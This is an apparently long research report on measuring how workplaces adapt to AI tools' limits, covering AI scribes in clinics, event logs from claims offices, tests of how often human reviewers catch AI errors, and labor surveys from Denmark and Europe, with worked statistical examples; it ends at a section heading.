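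Related experiments provide independent support, though they are not exact repeats. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade them. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote more, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on each caption. They also pasted text into 20.1% of captions, against 10.4% for the other group. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders rated those written for ChatGPT lower.

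Other studies found different responses. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Dawi, Lenk and Singer, 2026), 1,491 volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a charity that works on food insecurity. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11% to 14% among volunteers with little commitment to the cause and had no effect on the strongly committed. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers, who admitted to more exaggeration when they knew that an AI would evaluate their videos. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, a field study of real applicants, found that some AI interview designs increased honest or deceptive self-promotion and others reduced it. An AI judge affects how people behave, but the direction depends on the task, the person and the design of the system.

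### Adapting to a limit that may not exist

Participants in Goergen's experiments assumed, without being told, that an AI would care more about analytical qualities than a person would. To test whether this belief changed how participants ranked their own qualities, the researchers told one group that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't handle emotion and intuition, and asked them to write down a reason why an algorithm might focus on these. This group ranked their analytical qualities lower than people facing an algorithm without these instructions did, and slightly lower than people facing a human did. The algorithm's job was described the same way in both algorithm groups, so the new belief is the likely reason for the difference between them, though participants may also have guessed from the instructions what answer the researchers wanted.

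People can guess wrong about human judges too. Almog and colleagues suspect that their workers kept captions short for the graduate students because they expected a person to prefer concise writing, but the human graders rewarded length about twice as much as ChatGPT did. The workers may also have had another motive, since they said that a high score from a person would make them happier than one from ChatGPT. Someone who tries less hard because praise from software means little to them is not compensating for a weakness in the software.

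A coder who applies the four-question rule to these cases often can't name a limit. An applicant who hides her intuition from a model that would have valued it has at most attempted an accommodation, like a website owner whose llms.txt file no program ever requests. The applicant and the employer may still be harmed, so the case belongs in the records, but in a separate category for supposed limits.

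Researchers can test whether a limit is real by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether they stress analysis or intuition, then comparing the scores. If the analytical version scores higher even for a job that calls for intuition, applicants are compensating for a real weakness in the assessor. If the scores match, applicants are responding only to a belief about AI. The result would apply only to the system tested, since another employer's model might score the same pair differently.

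Clinicians could be wrong about AI scribes in the same way. A doctor might repeat "right arm" for the scribe when the draft would have included it anyway, because the patient had said it a minute earlier. Researchers can test this by deleting the doctor's sentence from the transcript, having the scribe draft the note several more times, and checking whether the new drafts still mention the right arm.

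### Recording visits with and without a scribe

Guo and colleagues call for research on "speak-to-document" practices. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, offers a starting point. Observers timed 169 consultations by nine experienced clinicians, each of whom worked one clinic session with a scribe and one without. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it. The length of consultations did not change significantly, but this doesn't rule out extra narration. The estimate is compatible with visits up to 1.1 minutes longer, and time saved on typing could have offset time spent talking.

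The observers did not record what anyone said. The clinicians also chose which session would use the scribe, so they could have picked an easier one. A study of speech could fix both problems by assigning the scribe to sessions at random and recording every visit on a separate device, with the patient's consent. The recorder might make people speak more carefully, but it would do so in both kinds of session.

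Someone would then remove any mention of the scribe from the transcripts, so that two coders could read them without knowing which visits had one. Video would let another researcher mark each time a patient pointed at something. The coders would look for three kinds of speech.

| Kind of speech | Would count | Would not count | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken location | A patient points, and someone then names the place | The doctor asks which knee hurts before the patient points | Share of pointing gestures put into words |
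| Narrated finding | "Your lungs sound clear" | "Take a deep breath" | Share of exam findings in the signed note that the clinician said aloud |
| Closing summary | The clinician restates the problems and plans at the end | The clinician gives the date of the next visit | Share of visits with a summary |

The shares make different visits comparable. A patient who comes in about blood pressure may have nothing to point at, so a raw count would make that visit look like one in which the clinician ignored the scribe. Coders should also note whether each remark uses plain or medical words and how many seconds it takes.

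Each clinician needs to serve as their own comparison. Suppose Dr. A names 80% of the places her patients point to when the scribe is on and 50% when it is off, while Dr. B names 30% and 10%. Their increases are 30 and 20 percentage points, for an average of 25. If Dr. A used the scribe in every visit and Dr. B never did, a comparison of scribe visits with other visits would give

80 − 10 = 70 percentage points,

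and most of that would be a difference between two doctors.

The study would have to be larger than the one in Singapore. If clinicians closed 30% of ordinary visits with a summary and 45% of scribe visits, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

visits of each kind. The 7.84 comes from the chosen chance of detection and the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Twenty clinicians could supply these visits with eight of each kind. If the scribe affects some clinicians much more than others, the researchers would need more clinicians, and recording extra visits by the same 20 would help less.

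Habits could carry over from one session to another. A clinician who has learned to narrate may keep doing it with the scribe off, which would make the scribe's effect look too small. The researchers should therefore also record clinicians before they first get a scribe and compare them with colleagues who are still waiting for one. Suppose the first group goes from two narrated findings per exam to five, while the waiting group goes from two to three. The difference-in-differences estimate is

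(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 findings.

If the first group still narrates four findings when the scribe is off, comparing their own sessions with and without the scribe would show an effect of only one finding.

The study should also test what patients understand, not just whether they liked the visit. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more, but they could have felt that way without knowing which pills to stop taking. After each visit, an interviewer who doesn't know whether the scribe was on could ask the patient to explain what the doctor found, what to do next and which symptoms should bring them back. The researchers would score the answers against a list that the clinician wrote right after the visit. They should include patients with limited English, since jargon is most likely to hurt them.

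Even if patients understand scribe visits better, the cause could be eye contact rather than narration. To separate the two, the researchers could ask clinicians to narrate in some visits without a scribe. If patients understand those visits better than ordinary ones, narration is useful in itself, and clinicians have a reason to continue even when a scribe no longer needs it. If patients understand them no better, or less well, they are sitting through narration that serves only the note.

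## Measuring workflows and decisions with event logs

Few offices would let researchers record their conversations, but most already keep timestamped records of their work. Claims software, for example, stores when each claim arrived, who opened it and what they did next. These records make up an event log, which lists each step in a case, when it happened, and which person or system did it. The log often goes back years before the office bought an AI model, so a researcher can measure the old workflow even if nobody had planned a study.

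### From five rows to a map of the work

Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct and compare workflows. According to *PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026), each row needs at least a case, an activity and a time. A study of AI also needs the actor, because a clerk's step and a model's step may have the same name. These five rows come from the invented claims office on a morning when the model drafted two decisions.

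| Case | Activity | Time | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Draft decision | 09:03 | Model |
| 502 | Draft decision | 09:20 | Model |
| 502 | Send decision | 09:21 | Model |
| 501 | Check draft | 10:40 | Clerk |
| 501 | Send decision | 10:52 | Clerk |

An analyst first groups the rows by case. Claim 501 went from drafting to checking to sending, while claim 502 went straight from drafting to sending. The analyst then counts how often one activity directly follows another within a case. In a log of thousands of claims, the most common transitions form a map of the usual path. Process miners call this step discovery.

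Conformance checking compares each case with a rule. If the office requires a clerk to check every draft, claim 502 broke the rule. The log doesn't show whether a clerk forgot or the manager had exempted small claims.

To find out when a process changed, the analyst can calculate the share of claims that follow the usual path each week. If the office handles 400 claims a week and 95% normally follow that path, chance alone will rarely move the weekly share by more than about 2 percentage points. A lasting drop to 80% means that people or software began working differently. The analyst can then compare the date of the drop with the dates of the model's arrival and other possible causes, such as a new manager or fraud policy. Companies such as Celonis and SAP Signavio sell software for this kind of analysis.

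### Six indicators

The same log can supply several indicators of accommodation. Each has at least one other explanation.

| Indicator | Formula | Another explanation for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks | Cases with a human check after a model step ÷ cases with a model step | A new law requires the check |
| Returned cases | Cases sent back for missing fields ÷ cases received | The model notices gaps that clerks overlooked |
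| Repeated steps | Cases in which any activity occurs more than once ÷ all cases | The software logs one step twice |
| Distinct paths | Number of different sequences of activities in a random 1,000 cases | Customers bring different kinds of claim |
| Refused exceptions | Unusual cases refused ÷ unusual cases decided | Managers tightened the policy |
| Overrides | Model recommendations that staff changed ÷ recommendations that staff reviewed | The model improved or got worse |

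The share of cases in which a person checks the model's work can't be calculated for the period before the model was introduced. Researchers could instead compare how many minutes staff spent checking each case before and after, whether a person or the model wrote the draft.

The number of distinct paths could fall or rise. An office might force all claims down one path because the model handles only that one well, or it might add detours for claims the model gets wrong. Larger logs contain more rare paths, so the samples from the two periods have to be the same size.

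Refused exceptions are the hardest to count, because the office's definition of an exception may change with the form. A claim that fits no item on the form's menu is an exception, but nobody needed that label when people made claims by letter. An experienced clerk could label a random sample of claims from both periods by the same standard. Even then, the count would leave out anyone who gave up on the form before submitting it.

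### Two claims offices compared

Suppose the claims office sent back 120 of every 1,000 claims for missing information before the model arrived, and 210 of every 1,000 afterward. Over the same months, a second office with no model went from 120 to 140, perhaps because the insurer had begun to ask all customers for more detail. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(210 − 120) − (140 − 120) = 70 returned claims per 1,000,

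or 7 percentage points.

Some of that could be chance, since a different 1,000 claims would have given slightly different rates. If a rate p comes from n claims, its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four rates add up. With 1,000 claims behind each rate, the standard error of the estimate is

√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.21 × 0.79 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 1,000] ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 7 ± 4.4, or about 3 to 11 points.

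This interval covers only random variation in which claims came in. It doesn't account for events that affect one office and not the other, such as the first office hiring a clerk who sends back any claim that is slightly unclear. If each rate were based on 10,000 claims, the interval would shrink to about 5.6 to 8.4 points, but the strict clerk would bias the estimate as much as before. Adding more offices would help, because the researcher could see how much return rates change in offices that didn't get a model.

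### Why the claims came back

As with the building-permit forms, the estimate doesn't reveal the cause. The model may be failing on claims that a clerk would have understood, it may be flagging missing receipts that clerks used to overlook, or the new form may be confusing. The log entry is "returned: missing information" in all three cases.

To learn more, a researcher could take a random sample of returned claims from each period and ask an experienced clerk which ones she could have decided without writing to the claimant. Suppose she could have decided 20% of the earlier returns and 40% of the later ones. Needless returns would then have risen from 24 to 84 per 1,000 claims:

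0.40 × 210 − 0.20 × 120 = 84 − 24 = 60.

These 60 are possible cases of accommodation. The other 30 of the 90 extra returns concern information that a clerk would also have needed. The researcher would repeat the exercise in the second office, then ask staff why they send such claims back.

The log is more useful for measuring part of the burden on the claimant. Its timestamps show how long the delay was between a claim's return and its resubmission, but not whether she spent that time looking for a receipt or waiting for a free evening.

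### What an override rate can hide

A claimant probably cares less about the number of steps than about whether anyone corrects the model when it is wrong. The override rate seems to measure this, but it depends on three other rates:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate.

The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that clerks correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct recommendations that they change. Suppose two offices have no false alarms. In one, the model is wrong on 2.2% of claims and clerks catch 90% of the errors. In the other, it is wrong on 20% and they catch 10%. Both offices have an override rate of about 2%, but the first sends out wrong decisions on 0.2% of claims and the second on 18%.

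*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and states that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. This rule is sensible only if the person has reviewed enough cases. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk who reviews 50 claims has a 61% chance of seeing no errors (0.99⁵⁰). After 500 claims, the chance is under 1%.

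Review times are also ambiguous. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a sensible worker would spend checking AI drafts, given how often the drafts are wrong and how much harm a missed error does. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and the AI model improves to make a tenth as many errors, the worker spends about 11.5 minutes less checking each task, as long as checking is still worthwhile. A worker who wrongly believes the model has improved that much spends about 12 minutes less. An event log would show nearly the same speed-up for both, but the second worker lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo derived these numbers from a theoretical model and tested only part of it, and only on AI reviewers, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how people behave.

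Researchers also need to define overrides carefully. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected details such as names and doses in AI-drafted notes, but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections. If every edit counts as an override, a doctor who only reformats notes will look like one who checks them closely for errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. The override rate would be very high if it included the drafts they ignored.

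### Inserting known errors

A researcher needs the catch rate to tell good advice from inattentive approval, and can measure it by deliberately putting errors into the review queue. In the claims office, the researcher would take old claims whose correct outcome is known and alter the model's recommendation on some of them, copying the kinds of error the model really makes. The altered and unaltered claims would go into the clerks' normal queue, and someone would stop them all before any money or letters went out.

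Suppose the clerks catch 60 of 100 inserted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. If they override 6% of ordinary recommendations and false alarms are rare, the model's error rate is roughly

0.06 / 0.60 = 10%,

and about 4% of claims go out with an error. The unaltered claims are there to check the assumption about false alarms, since a clerk who rejects everything would catch every inserted error.

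The result also depends on the inserted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers in which the first 100 errors planted in research papers were too easy to find. The test's developers made harder ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, notes that omissions may be particularly hard for human reviewers to find because they have to notice what is missing. A test for the claims office should therefore include drafts that omit the other driver's payment as well as drafts that get the amount wrong.

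Other industries already test people this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the United States. Airport security staff see fake weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies, and report that no company has published one. They caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. An office could reduce this problem by telling staff that tests happen throughout the year, but not which claims are tests.

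The clearest results from people come from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix the errors adequately. Some doctors evidently edited a faulty draft but left the error in, which is another reason not to count an edit as evidence that a doctor caught the error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

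Overseers of coding agents may have a similar problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 overseers were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

*For the record* also cites a more encouraging finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can catch many errors in some settings, so an office can't assume that a catch rate from another study applies to its own reviewers.

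An audit can be less artificial. A senior clerk would re-decide a random sample of finished claims without seeing the original decisions, to measure how many errors got past review. If clerks override 2% of recommendations, all of them correctly, and the audit finds errors in another 18%, the model was wrong on 20% and the clerks caught a tenth of its errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a similar record, noting for each defect in AI-generated work whether people found it during review or only later. This takes less work than an audit, but it misses defects that nobody finds.

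In the four-question rule, a clerk's check is an accommodation if the office added it because the model is unreliable, even if the clerk catches few of the model's errors. In that case, the office is spending staff time on a check that compensates for very little, and the model is making most of the decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". An event log can't identify them, because it shows the same "Check draft" row whether or not the clerk was paying attention.

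### An insurer's log

There is very little field evidence on these indicators. Most recent papers that combine process mining with language models propose tools. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to log agents' steps and costs, and tries it on 371 orders at a simulated coffee shop. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) uses eight years of records from a software project to design new agents. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) has students look for a change in a process over several years, but in a log invented for the course. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses real logs of police fines, sepsis care, loans and travel claims, but these were released between 2015 and 2020, before today's language models arrived.

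The closest real case to the claims office is If P&C Insurance, which has about 4 million customers in the Nordic and Baltic countries. *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's event log after it began using OpenAI's GPT-4o in one line of business in September 2024. The model reads claims and flags "claim parts" that need special treatment, though the company keeps secret what these are. Claim handlers also kept flagging them, and specialist investigators chose which to pursue.

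Over five months, the office registered 3,743 claims. Handlers flagged 68 and the model flagged 1,034, but investigators opened only 26 investigations. Both the handlers and the model had flagged 18 of those 26, the model alone five, and the handlers alone three. Faster flagging had moved the bottleneck to investigation, where the company had too few investigators to handle the extra flags, and it concluded that it needed more.

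Hiring those investigators could be capability use or an accommodation, depending on how many of the model's flags were right. The company had estimated earlier that handlers find 70% of real claim parts. If that was still true and all 68 of their flags were correct, there were about

68 / 0.70 ≈ 97

real ones, and more than 900 of the model's flags were false alarms. People who sort through false alarms are making up for a limit of the model. However, the company's experts thought the model's rate, 27.6% of claims, was about what they would expect. In that case the handlers had been missing more than 90% of the real ones, and the new investigators would be following up good leads. The log can't settle this because investigators pursued so few of the flags. They could find out by examining a random sample of a hundred.

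The study also has no true "before" period. Khayatbashi and colleagues compared the model with handlers who were working alongside it, and did not report how many claim parts the handlers flagged before September 2024. The handlers may have looked less carefully once they knew a model was also checking the claims.

The log at If doesn't include one possible accommodation, the machine translation of claims into English. The company ran the model on each claim twice, once in the original Finnish and once in the translation. The final version found 81% of the claim parts in a test set when it worked in English and 69% when it worked in Finnish, although three earlier versions had done better in Finnish. The translation is an accommodation if it makes up for weaker Finnish, but it takes up no one's time, and a researcher would learn of it only from the people who built the system.

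### Before and after ambient scribes

Hospitals have much better before-and-after data, because health-record software measures how long clinicians spend on each kind of task. Epic, which makes such software, gives hospitals these measurements in a database called Signal. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) used Signal to study the introduction of an AI scribe at the University of California, Irvine. After physicians began using the scribe, they spent significantly less time on notes and the notes got longer, particularly in the first month.

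A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the time clinicians spend on notes can also fall without an AI scribe. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians at the University of Chicago who used a scribe with 478 who didn't. Median time in notes fell by 0.5 minutes per appointment among users and by 0.2 minutes among nonusers. The users had volunteered and were already more proficient with the record software. After weighting the groups to make them similar, Pearlman and colleagues estimated that the scribe reduced average time in notes by 15.9%, or 1.8 minutes. The average can fall much more than the median if the savings are concentrated among clinicians who spend a long time writing notes.

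*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It uses a difference-in-differences design and covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. The two groups followed similar trends in most of the months before adoption, which supports the comparison.

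The overall saving was 2.6 minutes smaller than the saving on documentation. That gap is well within the margin of error, but Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may spend some of the saved time on other tasks, including reviewing documentation for accuracy. Time spent checking what the scribe wrote would count as an accommodation, unlike time spent answering patients' messages, but the study did not measure how clinicians used the saved time.

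Work can also move to a different part of the day. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors using a scribe spent 72.6 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during their shifts, but 9.1 more seconds afterward. An analysis of the shift alone would have missed the increase. Notes were shorter with the scribe in that study but longer at Irvine, so note length may depend mainly on the product's templates.

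Random assignment reduces the bias that arises when physicians volunteer to use an AI scribe. HealthDay's *AI based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time burnout* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual routine, with logged writing time as the main outcome. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a trial with the same three-group design, probably this one, in which one product reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies and found that AI tools reduced documentation time on average. Results varied widely, however, and about 93% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The pattern of results also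 suggested that small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished.

These studies are good evidence that scribes often save writing time, which is capability use, but they measure only the net effect, so they are poor evidence about accommodation. If a scribe saves a doctor five minutes of writing and she spends three minutes correcting its draft, the log shows a saving of two minutes, the same as for a scribe that saves two minutes and needs no correction. To distinguish these cases, a study would have to log time spent on the scribe's draft separately from time spent writing new text. None of the studies reports returned cases, repeated steps or refusals before and after a model was introduced, with a comparison group. The claims-office example shows how to calculate these indicators, but there are no published results to use.

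### What the log leaves out

Event logs record what software can detect, but people do a lot of work elsewhere. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that logs are incomplete and reflect software settings, employees' workarounds and the incentives people face. For example, a clerk who keeps a private spreadsheet of claims that the model gets wrong is adapting to the model every day, but the log doesn't record it. Watching a few clerks for a week would show how much of this adaptation the log misses.

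The new software may also change what gets logged. In the claims office, suppose that clerks used to phone some claimants for a missing detail and made no record of the call. The new system makes them return the claim instead. If there had been 50 such calls per 1,000 claims, the first office's true starting rate was 170, not 120. The estimate becomes

(210 − 170) − (140 − 120) = 20 per 1,000,

or 2 percentage points instead of 7. Most of the apparent effect would come from better records. An office can guard against this by keeping a paper tally of every request for information for a month before the switch and a month after.

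Software can also add false steps to a log. At If, a few of the model's predictions were logged several times because messages between parts of the system had timed out. Anyone counting repeated steps would have mistaken these entries for people redoing work. In Chicago, clinicians could review the scribe's draft before transferring it to the health record. If they edited it in the scribe company's app, Epic's timings probably wouldn't include that work, and the scribe would seem to save more time than it did.

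Researchers often depend on vendors for the data. Epic doesn't calculate after-hours documentation time for clinicians with very few appointments, so Pearlman and colleagues had to exclude some clinicians. Rotenstein and colleagues didn't know how often 452 of the 1,809 adopters used their AI scribe because some vendors could not supply usage data. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* relied on a vendor's figure for how much of each note physicians had edited. The largest set of editing records, in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, by Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), covers 1,295 clinicians. Some of the paper's authors are affiliated with the scribe's vendor, Tandem Health. A vendor has a reason to prefer measures that make its product look good, and outsiders can't easily recalculate the numbers, though that doesn't make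 them wrong.

A vendor may not disclose which model produced a draft. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a study at NYU Langone Health, users could not see the exact model version that produced the summaries they were reading. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through a study, the log will mix two models with different limits. An office that wants to measure how it accommodates a model's limits should therefore negotiate, before it signs the contract, for a raw log that includes every draft, edit and model version. It should also start collecting data several months before anyone switches the model on.

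## Measuring new tasks with labor surveys

Labor surveys reach workers in thousands of workplaces, whereas an event log covers one office and most offices never share theirs. In some countries, researchers can link the survey answers to official pay records. Economists have mostly used these surveys to study adoption, productivity and pay, so the answers show accommodation only indirectly.

### Why tasks can change before pay does

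Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Suppose a clerk at the claims office works 37 hours a week and used to spend 20 of them writing decisions. After the office adopts the model, she spends 8 of those 20 hours writing, 7 checking the model's drafts, and 5 on the phone with claimants who can't work out the new form. So 12 of the 20 hours now go to making up for the model's limits. But her total hours, salary and job title are the same, so the payroll and the national employment statistics won't show any change.

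Stable pay is poor evidence that work has stayed the same. A clerk's pay might change later, because many employers set pay once a year and a manager may want to see whether a time saving lasts before acting on it. The clerk might also finish early and take longer breaks, which no payroll system records.

To detect the change in the clerk's week, a survey has to ask about tasks as well as jobs. It also has to measure the time she spends on the model's mistakes separately from the time the model saves her, and ask why she does each new task. The sample should include people who don't use AI themselves, since a colleague's use of a chatbot can create work for them too.

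### New tasks in Denmark

The most detailed evidence comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). The two economists worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces completed the survey in late 2024. They linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

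Only about 22% of those invited are in the linked data. To test whether reluctant people would have answered differently, the researchers offered a lottery prize and varied its size at random. Larger prizes attracted more people, but their answers were similar to those of people offered smaller prizes. This gives some reassurance that those who never replied would also have answered similarly.

Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8% reported new types of task. The share was about 17% where employers did promote them. But employers could do this by encouraging use, providing a company chatbot or offering training, and the paper's estimates differ a lot between these. Adding the estimated effect of encouragement alone to the starting level gives

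8.0% + 3.9% = 11.9%.

Training alone gives 15.8%, and all three together give 18.0%. A company that only tells its staff to use chatbots should expect a figure closer to 12% than 17%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from the publisher, RFBerlin, puts the figure for "supportive workplaces" at one in five, which is too high even for employers that did all three.

These estimates compare workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation, but only at one point in time. A company that is already reorganizing may be more likely to run training courses, so the courses may not have caused the new tasks.

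About 4% of people who had never used a chatbot in their job also reported a larger workload because of chatbots. Among teachers the share was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI.

None of this had visibly affected pay. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employers encouraged use and 4% more if not, but the gap existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours after that date with a difference-in-differences design and found effects close to zero. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% over the following two years. The result was the same for users who reported new AI-related tasks, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not grow or shrink relative to others.

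Comparing chatbot users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. The researchers think any such change was small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The only change in the official records was in occupation, with chatbot users more likely to have switched to a new one.

### Sorting the new tasks

Respondents described their new tasks in their own words, and two coders sorted the AI-related ones into three broad groups. About 42% of these tasks involved generating content, 35% involved overseeing AI output, and 26% involved integrating AI into the workplace.

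It is tempting to add the last two figures and conclude that 61% of the new work serves the machine. However, the three shares add up to 103%, which is more than rounding should produce. The paper's appendix suggests a reason, since it lists writing a company's AI policy under both oversight and integration. If every task belongs to at least one group, the share that involves oversight, integration or both must be at least

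100% − 42% = 58%,

and at most 61%. The overlap is therefore small, but the groups don't correspond to accommodation and capability use. The table applies the four-question coding rule to examples from the appendix.

| Group | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Content generation | Marketing staff produce product descriptions with a chatbot | Capability use |
| Oversight | Journalists check facts in AI-generated text | Accommodation |
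| Oversight | Teachers look for homework that AI wrote | Neither |
| Integration | Developers give a coding assistant examples from their project | Accommodation |
| Integration | Teachers use chatbots in lessons | Capability use |
| Not AI-related | Staff handle complex tasks that AI can't solve | Accommodation, if AI was meant to do them |

Teachers look for AI-written homework because chatbots write well enough to pass as students. A better model would probably give them more of this work, so they aren't compensating for a limitation of AI. Staff who take over tasks that AI can't solve may be compensating for one, but the coders put this example outside the three groups because the work itself doesn't involve AI. Content generation also includes some hidden accommodation of AI's limitations, because the coders count editing an AI's draft for accuracy as drafting.

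Still, the oversight share gives a rough idea of scale. If each worker with new tasks had just one, and all of those tasks were AI-related, the share of users with a new oversight task would be

0.08 × 0.35 ≈ 3%

where employers did nothing, and 0.17 × 0.35 ≈ 6% where they promoted chatbots.

Those figures are inflated by teachers who look for AI-written homework, but the survey's wording probably makes them much too low. Respondents answered the question "Do you find that AI chatbots have increased your workload?" and could choose more of the same tasks, new types of task, or no. This wording captures new tasks only when people experience them as extra work. The clerk who now checks drafts for seven hours a week works no longer than before, so she could truthfully answer no.

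### Two studies that found no change in tasks

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, looked for new tasks across a much wider range of jobs, using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Interviewers met about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of that year. About 12% used generative AI at work. Asked whether technology had created new tasks for them or removed old ones, 34% said it had created some.

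AI users were 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report new tasks. But people whose jobs are already changing may be the first to try AI, in which case AI would not have caused the new tasks.

To separate the two explanations, Henseke grouped workers who used computers into 344 combinations of country and broad occupation. Henseke then predicted AI use in each group from how much of the occupation's work AI could speed up and how common AI was elsewhere in the country. About a quarter of workers in Luxembourg used AI, compared with under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. If AI creates tasks, the gap in new tasks between, for example, office professionals and drivers should be wider in Luxembourg. This method, which economists call a shift-share design, controls for differences that affect a whole country or a whole occupation, but not for other changes specific to one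 group, such as a move to remote work among office professionals in Luxembourg.

In the raw comparison, the rate of new tasks would be 65 percentage points higher in a group where everyone used AI than in a group where nobody did. Accounting for occupation reduced this gap to 40 points, and accounting for country as well reduced it to about 20. The shift-share estimate was 10 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Henseke concludes that early AI adoption had no detectable effect on workers' tasks.

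An experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025) handled selection better by randomly choosing which workers were offered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs like Word and Outlook. According to Henseke, access reduced the average time workers spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks.

### How the results fit together

The European estimate is much less precise than the phrase "no detectable effect" might suggest. Its standard error is 16.4 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is

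10 ± 1.96 × 16.4,

or from about −22 to +42 points. The Danish figures of 8% and 17% are well inside that range. The European study doesn't confirm them, but it doesn't contradict them either.

The Danish survey also asked specifically about chatbots, while the European one asked about technology in general. An accountant whose new bookkeeping software had already created tasks for her would answer yes to the European question, so a further task from a chatbot wouldn't change her answer. The Danish wording avoids this problem but relies on respondents to identify what caused their new tasks. Someone whose employer introduced a chatbot and hired a new manager in the same month may attribute a new task to the wrong one.

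The samples differ just as much. Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations where effects should appear first. The European survey includes cleaners and farm workers. The analysis of tasks was limited to computer users, but many of them have jobs that chatbots can do little to help with.

The Copilot result is easier to reconcile with the Danish one. A worker with a new AI assistant can answer emails faster without asking anyone, but she usually can't change who approves a contract. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers in the experiment mainly used Copilot for tasks that needed no coordination with others. In Denmark, new tasks were most common where the employer had organized training, so the mix of tasks may depend on changes that an experiment on individual workers leaves out. The experiment also doesn't rule out accommodation within a task, such as time spent fixing Copilot's email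 drafts.

All of these results are from an early period, and generative AI tools have improved greatly since then. Henseke cites surveys in which the share of US workers who use generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% by early 2026. A null result from early 2024 is therefore weak evidence about work in late 2026.

### A later survey from South Korea

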